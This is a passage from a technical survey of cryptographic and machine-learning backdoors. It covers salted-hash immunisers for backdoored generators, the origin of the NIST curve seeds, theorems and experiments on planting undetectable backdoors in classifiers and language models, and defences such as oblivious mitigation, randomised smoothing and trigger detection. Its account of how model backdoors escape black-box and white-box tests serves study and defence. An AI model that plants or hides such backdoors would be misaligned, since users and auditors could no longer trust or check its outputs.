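The attacker eventually learns the salt and could then guess a raw output and hash it to check for a match. Dodis and colleagues had to prove that the back door does not make such guesses easy. If the attacker could often guess an output, two users who started from independent random states would often get the same output, and anyone could notice the repeats without knowing the secret. For 256-bit outputs that repeat no more often than chance, a single guess succeeds with probability at most 2^−128. An attacker who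 computed 2^60 hashes to attack a million outputs would succeed with probability at most about 2^−48.

A block cipher does not work in this case, because the attacker can use the salt to decrypt its output and recover the generator's raw output. The salted hash also requires that the generator have no access to the salt. If the generator is a program that can read the salt from the user's computer, the public case applies.

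In the private case, a pseudorandom function works, but someone with an honest one and a secret key could use it to generate random bits and wouldn't need the suspect generator. Dodis and colleagues therefore looked for something simpler and found that XOR with a fixed secret string is not enough. Suppose the secret is 0110 and the generator outputs 1011 and then 0001. The immunised values are 1101 and 0111. Their XOR is 1010, the same as the XOR of the raw outputs, because the secret cancels out. The generator can therefore hide its encrypted state in the differences between consecutive outputs. Once the attacker has the state, they can predict a raw output and XOR it with the immunised one to recover the secret. Multiplying by a secret number fails in a similar way, because dividing one output by another cancels the secret.

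The security proof for the salted hash assumes either that the hash function is a random oracle or that it satisfies an unusually strong condition. Ball, Dodis and Goldin (2023) proved in *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* that the usual kind of proof, which treats the attacker as a black box, cannot derive the security of a salted immuniser for one generator from any assumption that an efficient test could refute. This makes a better proof hard to find, because cryptographers prefer assumptions of that kind. One example is the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard, which anyone able to factor them could refute by factoring one.

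Ball and colleagues also studied immunisers that combine the outputs of two backdoored generators and need no salt. Hashing both outputs together works if the hash function is a random oracle, which supports the use of two isolated generators in the watchdog model. XORing the outputs does not work in their setting. They concluded that practical immunisers probably exist, but that their security is unlikely to rest on a standard assumption.

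### Hashing the parameter

In the 2016 work that introduced the watchdog model, Russell and colleagues avoided the need for a salt by changing the specification so that the generator hashes the published parameter and uses the hash instead. The impossibility result for the public case does not apply, because it covers only functions of the generator's output.

Hashing helps because a back door depends on a special relationship between the parameter and the designer's secret. Suppose a given secret works for only one parameter in 2^100. A designer who can choose the parameter freely can publish one that works. If users hash the parameter first, the designer has to find an input whose hash works, which takes about 2^100 attempts. For Dual EC, the specification could convert its points to bits, hash them and convert the result back to points. The designer could still pick a secret number and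 compute the matching point, but would have no practical way to find an input that hashes to it.

If the generator is secure with a random parameter, no single secret can break it for a large share of the parameters, because that secret would then often break it with a random one. The method relies on this assumption, so it cannot fix a design that is weak with every parameter.

An offline watchdog tests the attacker's code, including the hash function, with the published parameter and random starting states. Testing a single step is enough, even though users run the generator for many, because a correct step produces a new state that also looks random.

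Dodis and colleagues' salted hash suits users who must keep an existing generator but can obtain an honest salt after the generator's design is fixed. Russell and colleagues' method works without an honest salt but requires a new specification and tested code.

Hashing also does not stop the designer from trying many inputs and publishing the one they like best. How much this matters depends on how many inputs they could have tried.

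### The seeds of the NIST curves

In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now protect much of the web. The curves in common use have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p).

Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that nearly every b should give a secure curve, but someone might in principle construct one that does not. The standard derives b by hashing a 160-bit *seed*, so anyone can check that the two match. However, the NSA supplied the seeds and did not explain where they came from. It could hardly have picked a weak b and worked backwards to a seed, but if it knew of a weakness that nobody else had discovered, it could have tried seeds until one gave a weak curve.

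For years nobody could reproduce the seeds. In 2019 NIST replied to a freedom of information request, published in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, that it had no documents about their origin. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who reportedly generated them, remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not the exact words. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the original wording.

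Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the company's AI model had traced the seeds to drand48, an ordinary random number generator included in many operating systems, which had been started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. For P-256, the most widely used curve, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator and tried each block as a seed, and the 1,842nd block is the seed in the standard.

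A match like this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and none of the published seeds that Valsorda lists comes after the 7,026th block. Taking 7,026 blocks for every second gives about 2^39 candidates. An unrelated 160-bit seed would be among them with probability about 2^−121, and the procedure reproduces the seeds of all five curves.

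The derivation also limits how much choice the NSA had. The agency could have picked a convenient second, and nobody has explained why about half of the seeds that pass the known tests are missing from the standard. Valsorda allowed for both by assuming that the NSA could choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves for each, which gives about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to use 70 bits of freedom, about a trillion times as many options, to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves. Valsorda concluded that the discovery completely rules out their method.

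If one curve in a trillion had a secret weakness, someone with a billion options would have about a 0.1% chance of finding one. This estimate assumes a fixed procedure. If the NSA had also chosen among a thousand similar procedures, it would have had 40 bits of freedom, still far short of 70. The discovery does not rule out a weakness common enough to find within a billion attempts, but Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued in 2015 that even a rarer one would probably have been found after so many years of study. Cook considers the curves exonerated, and Valsorda now recommends them over Bernstein's Curve25519, their best-known rival.

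Designers can avoid such doubts by publishing a derivation at the start. The Brainpool curves of 2005, for example, used seeds computed from the digits of π and e. Designers still have some choice in the derivation, however. One who considered 20 mathematical constants, 10 hash functions and 50 ways of formatting the input would have 10,000 curves to choose from. A derivation is more convincing when it is simple and leaves few options.

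A published derivation also helps users detect a later substitution. Whoever changed the Dual EC point in Juniper's routers apparently replaced the test values as well, according to Paterson (2017). Checking the product against its own test values would not have revealed the change. A customer who could recompute the original point from a published rule would have seen the difference.

### Proof systems with a malicious setup

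Some proof systems need a public string that an honest party is supposed to generate, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' firewalls for multi-party computation. The two main guarantees of these systems are *soundness*, which means that nobody can prove a false statement, and *zero knowledge*, which means that a proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

In 2016 Mihir Bellare, Georg Fuchsbauer and Alessandra Scafuro studied which guarantees of a non-interactive proof system can survive if an attacker chooses its common reference string. They proved that a system that stays sound with a malicious string cannot have zero knowledge, even with an honest string, except for statements anyone could easily check without a proof. By definition, zero knowledge requires a way to generate the string together with a secret that lets its holder produce convincing proofs without knowing why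 a statement is true. An attacker who generates the string this way can keep the secret and use it to prove false statements.

However, a proof system that is sound only when the string is honest can still be zero-knowledge when the string is malicious. Provers can therefore keep their secrets even if they distrust whoever generated the string, but verifiers still have to trust that party.

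## Undetectable backdoors in machine learning models

Training a machine learning model takes computing power and expertise that many organisations lack, so they often pay another company to do it or download a finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that outsources to a company the training of a loan classifier, a program that reads an applicant's details and approves or refuses the loan. The classifier is as accurate as the company promised when the bank tests it on held-back data. But the company can turn any refusal into an approval by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants.

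The company has planted a *model backdoor*, a hidden property of a trained model that lets someone use a secret to control its output on inputs they choose. Goldwasser and colleagues used definitions and proofs from cryptography to work out whether the bank could detect it.

### Substituted algorithms and substituted training

| | Algorithm substitution attack | Model backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker replaces | An implementation of a public specification | The training run that produces the model |
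| The attacker's secret | The subversion key | The backdoor key |
| The tester sees | Outputs, and sometimes the code | Outputs, and sometimes all the weights |
| The attacker usually gains | The user's secrets | Control over the model's answers |

The main difference is that a subverted encryption program usually sends secrets out in ordinary traffic, which the attacker only has to intercept, while a model backdoor lets commands in through altered inputs, which someone has to supply. Cryptographic attacks triggered by inputs are therefore the closer parallel, especially the backdoored hash functions and signature checks of Bellare, Riepel and Shea, which also give the attacker a wrong answer instead of a secret. Attackers can deliver a trigger more easily to a bank's model than to a victim's encryption program, because a bank invites strangers to submit applications.

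A tester also has no single correct result to compare a trained model with, as they would with a deterministic algorithm. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two honest runs on the same data produce different *weights* (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and nobody can say what an individual weight should be.

Goldwasser and colleagues compare two procedures, the agreed training method and the attacker's version of it, which also produces a backdoor key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish models produced by one procedure from models produced by the other. A tester with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the answers, while one with white-box access can inspect every weight. An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test.

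Goldwasser and colleagues discuss kleptography in one paragraph. They call Young and Yung's work "prescient", note that it also used cryptography to plant back doors, and mention Dual EC. The paragraph does not mention algorithm substitution attacks.

### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

The black-box theorem assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient black-box test can detect. The attacker can even add the backdoor to a finished classifier without seeing its training data.

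The proof uses digital signatures, as Bellare, Riepel and Shea later did for their backdoored hash function. An altered input activates the backdoor only if it contains the attacker's valid signature. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find any input on which the honest and backdoored models differ, even by reading the weights. The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that someone who has seen many altered inputs still cannot make a new one. This property is close to exclusivity.

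However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. An inspector might therefore discover the backdoor but could not use it.

### Tampering with the training randomness

The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. One concerns *random Fourier features*, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It uses a network with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer picks at random and leaves fixed. Training only determines how to combine that layer's outputs.

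The attacker follows this method exactly, on the client's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The client then receives the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even with all this information, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, as long as a problem called *continuous learning with errors* is hard. The problem is to tell ordinary random noise from noise with a faint repeating pattern in one secret direction. An efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on such problems being hard.

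The biased-ciphertext attack also tampered only with an honest algorithm's random numbers, but the tester never saw them in that attack, while here the trainer can reveal them. A proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data therefore does not rule out a backdoor unless it also shows that the random numbers were generated honestly.

The second white-box theorem covers random ReLU networks, another type of network with one hidden layer. It relies on the hardness of *sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Researchers believe this is hard because an efficient solution would also find a *planted clique*, a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random social network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that this guarantee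 is weaker than the usual cryptographic one, because a tester's advantage approaches zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible.

The random-features backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who compares one altered input with the original learns the key. If an attacker sold altered loan applications, buyers could learn the key this way and start selling their own. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who can see all the weights.

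Their results also limit what anyone can certify about a model. Even honest models usually have *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed slightly in a way that causes a wrong answer. Suppose a training method provably produced models with none. If that method had an undetectable backdoor, an attacker could produce a model in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust model.

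### Building the random-features backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues did not implement their construction, but Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, from Old Dominion University and an NSA laboratory, did so four years later using ordinary scientific software. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), they trained small two-class models on inputs of 64 to 128 numbers. In their main test, the backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time and a clean one 68.4%. The real key reversed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers, and at least 99.8% after they changed one parameter.

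None of the statistical tests found a significant difference between backdoored and clean models, either in their weights or in their answers. This is weak evidence of undetectability, because the tests were general-purpose and might miss a backdoor of this kind. A comparison of two clean models also found no difference, which shows that the tests do not raise false alarms, but not that they would catch a backdoor.

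Collins and colleagues warn that they chose these sizes for convenience and that nothing shows them to be cryptographically meaningful. The secret pattern involved between 5 and 40 coordinates, whereas practical lattice cryptography uses hundreds of dimensions. The experiment shows that the mechanism works and needs no special tools, but the claim that the backdoor is undetectable still depends on the theorem.

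### How much power the key gives

A backdoor key may add little if the model has adversarial examples anyway. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the 2022 paper did not check whether someone without the key could find adversarial examples just as well. They report that for the random-features backdoor, an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, which they learned from Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

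Collins and colleagues' measurements fit this criticism. In their main test, a random key reversed 48.9% of the answers. If repeated attempts are roughly independent, an outsider who tried five random keys on the same input would reverse the answer about 96% of the time. The criticism does not affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable, but it means the attacker gains little that others lack, because the bank's classifier would be unreliable and almost anyone could manipulate it.

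Bogdanov and colleagues measure this extra power as *backdoor strength*. They study backdoors that make a model give nearly the same output for two different inputs, which they call a collision. The strength is

(the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve) / (the largest difference in outputs that the key holder ever gets).

If outsiders can get two outputs to within 0.1 of each other and the key holder always gets them to within 0.001, the strength is 100. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder power that no efficient outsider has. The random-features backdoor has a strength below 1.

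### A backdoor hidden from unlimited computing power

Their own theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- the first layer is random, stays fixed during training, and compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m;
- the later layers neither shrink nor stretch differences too much;
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in an image file.

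Any efficient method of training such networks has a backdoored version that differs only in how it generates the random first layer. The *total variation distance* between the honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. This distance equals the advantage of the best possible test for telling them apart, even with unlimited computing time. The 2022 white-box theorems assume that some problem is hard to solve, but this backdoor stays hidden without such an assumption.

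The backdoor's strength depends on a computational assumption, because anyone with unlimited computing power could find the key by trying every possibility. If standard lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least about 2^(n/m), divided by a factor that depends on the network's size and how much the later layers distort distances. When n is 100 times m, √(m/n) is 0.1 and 2^(n/m) is about 10^30. More compression, meaning a larger n/m, therefore makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

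An advantage of √(m/n) is small but not negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that achieves it up to a constant factor. The test relies on the sum of the squared first-layer weights, which is slightly smaller in a backdoored model than in an honest one. By a rough calculation, with n again 100 times m, the test has an advantage of about 0.03 on a single model, but applying it to 800 models from the same trainer would raise the advantage to about 0.7. The theorem therefore gives less protection to an attacker who backdoors every model they sell than to one who backdoors a single model.

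The key also gives less control than the loan company had. Its holder can produce a second input that the model treats like the first, which could cause missed detections or false matches, but cannot choose the output freely. The same property could let a trainer prove that a model is theirs by revealing the key, and anyone could check the claim with two queries.

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on a network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using the network's output was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so useful learning is still possible under the conditions. However, the first layer reduced 784 numbers to 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little concealment at this size. The researchers left the exact distance to future work.

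In a separate test on single layers with 100 inputs, the key holder found collisions hundreds of millions of times closer than the best that three other algorithms found. The researchers made this backdoor far stronger than the theorem allows, so the statistical guarantee does not apply. They think efficient tests might still fail to detect it, but have not proved this.

### Obfuscated models

To prove that nobody can tell a backdoored model from an honest one, researchers have to specify what honest models look like. This is easy for a layer of random numbers, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that honest companies obfuscate their models before releasing them.

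Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does. With *indistinguishability obfuscation*, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if such obfuscation and one-way functions exist, a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The result holds for any training method, as long as the model is obfuscated after training.

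Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation and judged its guarantees too weak for white-box undetectability. The new theorem is consistent with that judgment because it compares the backdoored model with an obfuscated honest model, not an ordinary one. Companies have reasons to obfuscate models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use and that the resulting honest models are contrived. A buyer would therefore have good reason to question an obfuscated model today.

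### Image classifiers

In 2026, two teams tried to extend the sparse PCA approach to image classifiers used in practice. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, started with trained classifiers. Their honest model was the same classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. They proved that under certain conditions the noise hardly ever changes the classifier's answers, so the noisy version has no backdoor of its own. Distinguishing it from the backdoored version is then at least as hard as sparse PCA. As with the 2022 ReLU networks, a tester's advantage approaches zero but is not negligible.

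They tested three networks on three sets of images. One network was a Vision Transformer, which uses the same basic design as language models.

| Images | Altered images that got the attacker's answer | Largest loss of accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 93.5–99.6% | 8.5 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 75.5–95.5% | 9.1 points |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 60.8–75.0% | 7.9 points |

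Three published detection methods had a mean advantage of only 0.12. The backdoored models' loss of accuracy is a more serious problem for the claim of undetectability. The noisy honest models were at most about 0.2 points less accurate than the originals, so a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could identify many of the backdoored models by measuring their accuracy. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, and some of these networks were evidently too small for it to apply. This test would work much less well on the Vision Transformer, which lost at most 1.4 points.

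Eggen and colleagues criticise the choice of honest model, because ordinary training does not add this noise to the weights. Choudhary and colleagues had argued that this does not matter, since a sound detector must approve every harmless model, including the noisy ones. Their argument holds for a detector that must never reject a harmless model, but an auditor could refuse models with unexplained noise even if some of them were harmless.

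Eggen and colleagues avoided adding such noise by amplifying a direction that the network already used to tell two classes apart. A trigger could then push images from one class into the other. They tested a ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. On average, between 85% and 100% of the altered images were classified as the attacker intended. The Vision Transformer lost at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, and the ResNet18 lost up to 9.

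They conjecture that no practical test can detect this backdoor, but they have no proof. The 2022 proof does not apply because it requires a random secret direction, and a tester could estimate this backdoor's direction from the model.

The backdoor's contribution also varied widely, as the team found by giving the same altered images to clean models. In one test on blood cells, the images fooled the backdoored Vision Transformer 89% of the time and never fooled the clean one. In one test on tissue samples, they fooled the backdoored model every time and the clean one 96% of the time, so the backdoor added almost nothing.

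### How far these models are from current language models

The backdoors in the white-box theorems of 2022 and in Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem are hidden in a layer of random weights that training never changes. Developers of language models normally train every layer, and then often train the finished model further. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor in the starting weights could survive such training. Choudhary and colleagues' theorem covers trained weights, but only in the last few layers of an image classifier. The networks in these experiments are also small. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while the largest open language models have hundreds of billions or more.

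Only Kalavasis and colleagues extend their theorem to language models. A prompt is made of words, so an attacker cannot change it imperceptibly, the way they could change the last digits of a loan amount. The researchers therefore assume that some steganographic method can hide the command in ordinary text. The result also requires obfuscation, and language models are too large for any current obfuscation method.

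Eggen and colleagues mention another backdoor for language models, which Andis Draguns and others published in 2024. Even a tester who has all the weights cannot efficiently find an input that activates it. But it is not white-box undetectable, so a tester might still find signs that a backdoor exists.

Many companies let customers query a language model but keep its weights private. An attacker inside such a company would not need the white-box results, because they could put a signature check in the software around the model. Customers could not activate the backdoor without forging a signature. For language models with public weights and no obfuscation, none of these theorems shows either that a backdoor can be undetectable or that testers can find one.

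## Repairing a model without finding its backdoor

A bank that buys a loan classifier may be unable to tell whether it contains a backdoor, but it may still be able to use the model safely. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies *backdoor mitigation*, which means producing safe outputs from a possibly backdoored model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

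Their methods extend research from the 1980s on self-correcting programs.

### Correcting a program that sometimes errs

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Someone who wants to know x + y, but worries that the program may get that sum wrong, can pick a random number u and have the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. The u cancels out. Modulo 100, with x = 37, y = 45 and u = 80, the program computes 37 + 80 = 17, 45 − 80 = 65, and 17 + 65 = 82, which is correct.

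Each call has about a 15% chance of hitting a faulty input, so a run of three calls fails with probability at most about 45%. Because this is less than half, the user can repeat the process with new values of u and take the most common answer, without learning which inputs are faulty. After 1,001 runs, the chance that most runs were wrong is below one in 1,000, and after 2,001 runs it is about three in a million.

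This works only because the faults are scattered. An attacker could make the program fail whenever the first number is 37, which affects 1% of inputs but spoils every run in the example. A defence against a malicious model therefore needs more carefully chosen queries.

### What a secure repair guarantees

The definition of secure mitigation starts with a *canonical* source of models that the user would trust, such as honest training. This source may depend on the true data but not on the model the user bought. A mitigator is secure if, for every sufficiently accurate model it is given, it outputs a model that is also accurate and is essentially the same as one from the canonical source. In the strictest version, the total variation distance between the distributions of the two models is negligible, so even a test with unlimited computing power could not tell them apart.

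The seller's choice of model therefore has almost no effect on what the user ends up with, whether or not the model had a backdoor. Reverse firewalls offer a similar guarantee, since an attacker cannot tell from the cleaned traffic whether the subversion worked. Secure mitigation does not guarantee that every answer is correct. A canonical loan classifier may still refuse a good applicant, but the seller cannot choose which one.

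The guarantee requires the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with some labelled examples. It also requires the true labels to have a suitable mathematical structure, which the buyer usually has to assume. An attacker can control the model but not the true labels, so the definition does not require the seller to be honest.

A buyer with enough data could ignore the supplied model and train a new one, so mitigation is useful only if it takes far fewer resources than training. A *global* mitigator produces a complete clean model. A *local* mitigator produces only the clean model's answer to one input, which can take far fewer resources than producing the whole model.

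### Rebuilding the whole model

The global mitigator of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues handles yes/no inputs, written as +1 and −1, when every combination of inputs is equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of them. For example, the majority vote of three inputs a, b and c is

½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc.

A function is *Fourier-heavy* with threshold τ if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority vote has τ = ½, even if the model also receives a thousand inputs that do not affect the vote.

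The mitigator works in three steps:

1. It queries the supplied model and uses an algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin to list the products with large weights.
2. It discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from the buyer's own labelled examples.
3. It adds up the weighted products to form a new model.

The supplied model can influence only the list. If the model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true weight. Products in the true function then have weights of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and all others have weights of at most τ/3. Every sufficiently accurate model therefore produces the same list, whatever backdoor it contains.

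The mitigator only needs to query the model, not see its weights, but the model must be very accurate. For yes/no answers, the theorem requires the supplied model's error rate to be at most (τ/12)². For the majority vote, this is one error in 576 inputs. Even at τ = 1, the largest possible value, the model must be right at least 99.3% of the time. The theorem would therefore not cover the paper's opening example, in which a tax authority buys a fraud detector with 90% accuracy.

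In theory, repairing a model can be much faster than learning the function from random examples. For yes/no functions whose products each contain at most log₂ n of the n input variables, the known method of learning from random examples takes time that grows roughly as n^(log n), or about 10^30 for n = 1,024. Computer scientists conjecture that no such learning method runs in polynomial time, but the mitigator does. However, the guaranteed threshold for these functions is only 2/n. With 1,024 variables, the supplied model could be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

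### Correcting one answer at a time

For models that predict numbers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues designed local mitigators. One is for cases where the true answer is close to a linear function of n numbers and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region, such as a ball. To correct the model's answer at an input x*, the mitigator picks two random points on a line through x* and gets the model's answer at each. It draws a straight line through the two answers and extends it to x*. It then repeats this with other points and takes the median result.

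For example, suppose the points are 8 and 10 units from x*, and the model outputs 17 and 21. The outputs rise by 2 per unit, so the output at x* should be 17 − 8 × 2 = 1. The mitigator never queries the model at x*, where the attacker may have planted a wrong answer.

The mitigator has to pick the points so that each one, taken alone, is evenly distributed over the whole region. An attacker can then spoil many queries only by making the model wrong on a large share of all inputs, which would show up in an accuracy test. To achieve this, the mitigator picks points near the surface far more often than it would by sampling evenly along the line. If x* is the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, even sampling would put half the points within half the radius, a zone that contains only 1/2^100 of the ball's volume. The attacker could corrupt that entire zone without any measurable loss of accuracy.

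This mitigator needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n, whereas training a new linear model takes at least on the order of n examples. However, the corrected answers are less precise, because extending a line magnifies small errors. If the model in the example had answered 21.1 instead of 21, the corrected answer would have been 0.6 instead of 1. In many dimensions, the two points are usually at almost the same distance from x*, which magnifies errors further. To guarantee answers within δ, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For n = 100, guaranteeing answers within ±1 requires a model that is usually accurate to ±0.0005. The attacker can still decide where the answer falls within the guaranteed margin.

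An improved version uses labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true data is harmless. Errors then grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n. The attacker can make individual corrected answers vary more, but they still average out to the true value.

The same approach works for polynomials. For a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through the answers. A new training run for a polynomial of degree 3 in n = 100 variables would have to estimate up to 176,851 coefficients, but the mitigator needs only four points per attempt. However, errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d, about 700 million in this example even without the constants.

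Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the goal is to recover the true answer. For example, on a ball of radius 1, the functions 0 and 1 − r², where r is the distance from the centre, differ by 1 at the centre. But in 10,000 dimensions, almost all of the ball lies so close to its surface that the chance of them differing by more than 0.01 at a random point is only about 10^−22. A model that always answers 0 would look accurate whichever function is the true one, so querying it cannot reveal the true value at the centre.

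Precision is not a problem in modular arithmetic. Alam and Saalmann (2026) describe this older method in *Backdoors in ML*, their notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa, who co-wrote the 2024 paper. If the model is wrong on at most one in 3(d + 1) inputs, it is right at all d + 1 points on a random line at least two-thirds of the time. The curve through those answers gives the exact answer at x*, and repeating the process makes the result reliable.

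### When a repair costs as much as retraining

No method that only queries the model can mitigate backdoors efficiently for every possible population. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues derive this from a theorem that Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009. If a universal mitigator existed and the seller supplied a perfect model, the mitigator would be learning the true labels by querying the model on inputs of its choice. Feldman showed that such queries help little when a learner must work for every population, because the learner could instead collect random examples, treat them as the whole population, and answer its own queries from them. The mitigator would therefore save almost nothing over training from random examples.

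The argument fails if the mitigator only has to handle a particular kind of population, because a small collection of examples may not resemble that population. For instance, when inputs are uniformly distributed, cryptographers believe that nobody can efficiently learn certain functions from noisy random examples, although the same functions are easy to learn with queries. The approach therefore has to restrict the population.

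Even then, the labels need structure, because if each input's label were random, an answer about one input would reveal nothing about any other. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that, in that case, a mitigator that used k labelled examples and q queries could do no better than a learner with about 2(k + q) examples. They left open whether a mitigator that reads the model's weights could avoid some of these limits.

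### Averaging over nearby inputs

*Randomised smoothing* makes weaker assumptions about the task. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy version, and takes the average or most common answer. Researchers developed the method against adversarial examples. A theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter states that if one of two answers comes up with probability p under noise of size σ, it remains the most common answer for all inputs within a distance of

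σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is about 0.64.

In their 2022 work on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that smoothing can also neutralise a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input. They assumed that the true answer changes gradually and that inputs are evenly distributed, but allowed the model to be malicious. For answers between −1 and 1, smoothing adds an average error of at most 2Lσ√d, where L limits how fast the true answer changes, σ sets the amount of noise and d is the number of input values. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the answers less accurate.

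An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. They can also use an error-correcting code so that the trigger survives the noise.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues identified a further weakness in smoothing. An attacker who wants a wrong answer on one particular tax return can corrupt the model's answers on all similar returns too. The model then gives the wrong answer on every noisy version of that return, so the smoothed model is also wrong. Few real returns are similar enough to be affected, so the model's measured accuracy hardly changes. A local mitigator avoids this problem because its queries are spread over the whole population. In the lecture slides for *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026) called this approach "less general, but stronger guarantees".

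Smoothing can also cover the training process. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) added noise to both the training data and the input, and found that certification was possible in theory but worked only to a limited extent on a set of handwritten digits. The method would not help a bank that buys a finished model. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can weaken the certificates. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020), such an attack reduced the average certified distance for a chosen class by more than 30%.

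### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance might still recognise its trigger in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this possibility at the Alignment Research Center with the following game:

1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs and an honest classifier.
2. A referee draws a random trigger from that population.
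3. The attacker writes a backdoored classifier that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the honest one on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest classifier with a random input or the backdoored one with its trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the classifier's full code.

A class of classifiers is *defendable* if the defender has a strategy that almost always wins. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose two classifiers that the defender cannot tell apart. The game therefore fits a seller whose backdoor must work for any customer, rather than one who wants to favour a single person chosen in advance.

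The secure mitigation model reverses these roles, so nature chooses the population and the attacker chooses the input. It also requires less of the defense, because a mitigator only has to give a canonical answer, while a defender in the game has to determine whether the classifier's answer on the input is the original one.

With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than one divided by this dimension. To do so, the defender trains several new classifiers, each on a small random sample labelled by the suspect classifier, and rejects the input if most of them disagree with the suspect classifier on it. The samples are small enough that most contain no corrupted labels. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million,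 each sample has about 200,000 examples, and the proof gives the defender at least about a 98.5% chance of winning.

If a class of classifiers can be learned efficiently, this strategy is efficient too. Some defences are even faster than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes/no questions, and each path ends in an answer. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to be at the end of a long path, so the defender can reject any input that follows an unusually long one. Honest inputs rarely follow such paths when inputs are evenly distributed. In a tree with 1,000 paths, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of following one with 30 or more questions.

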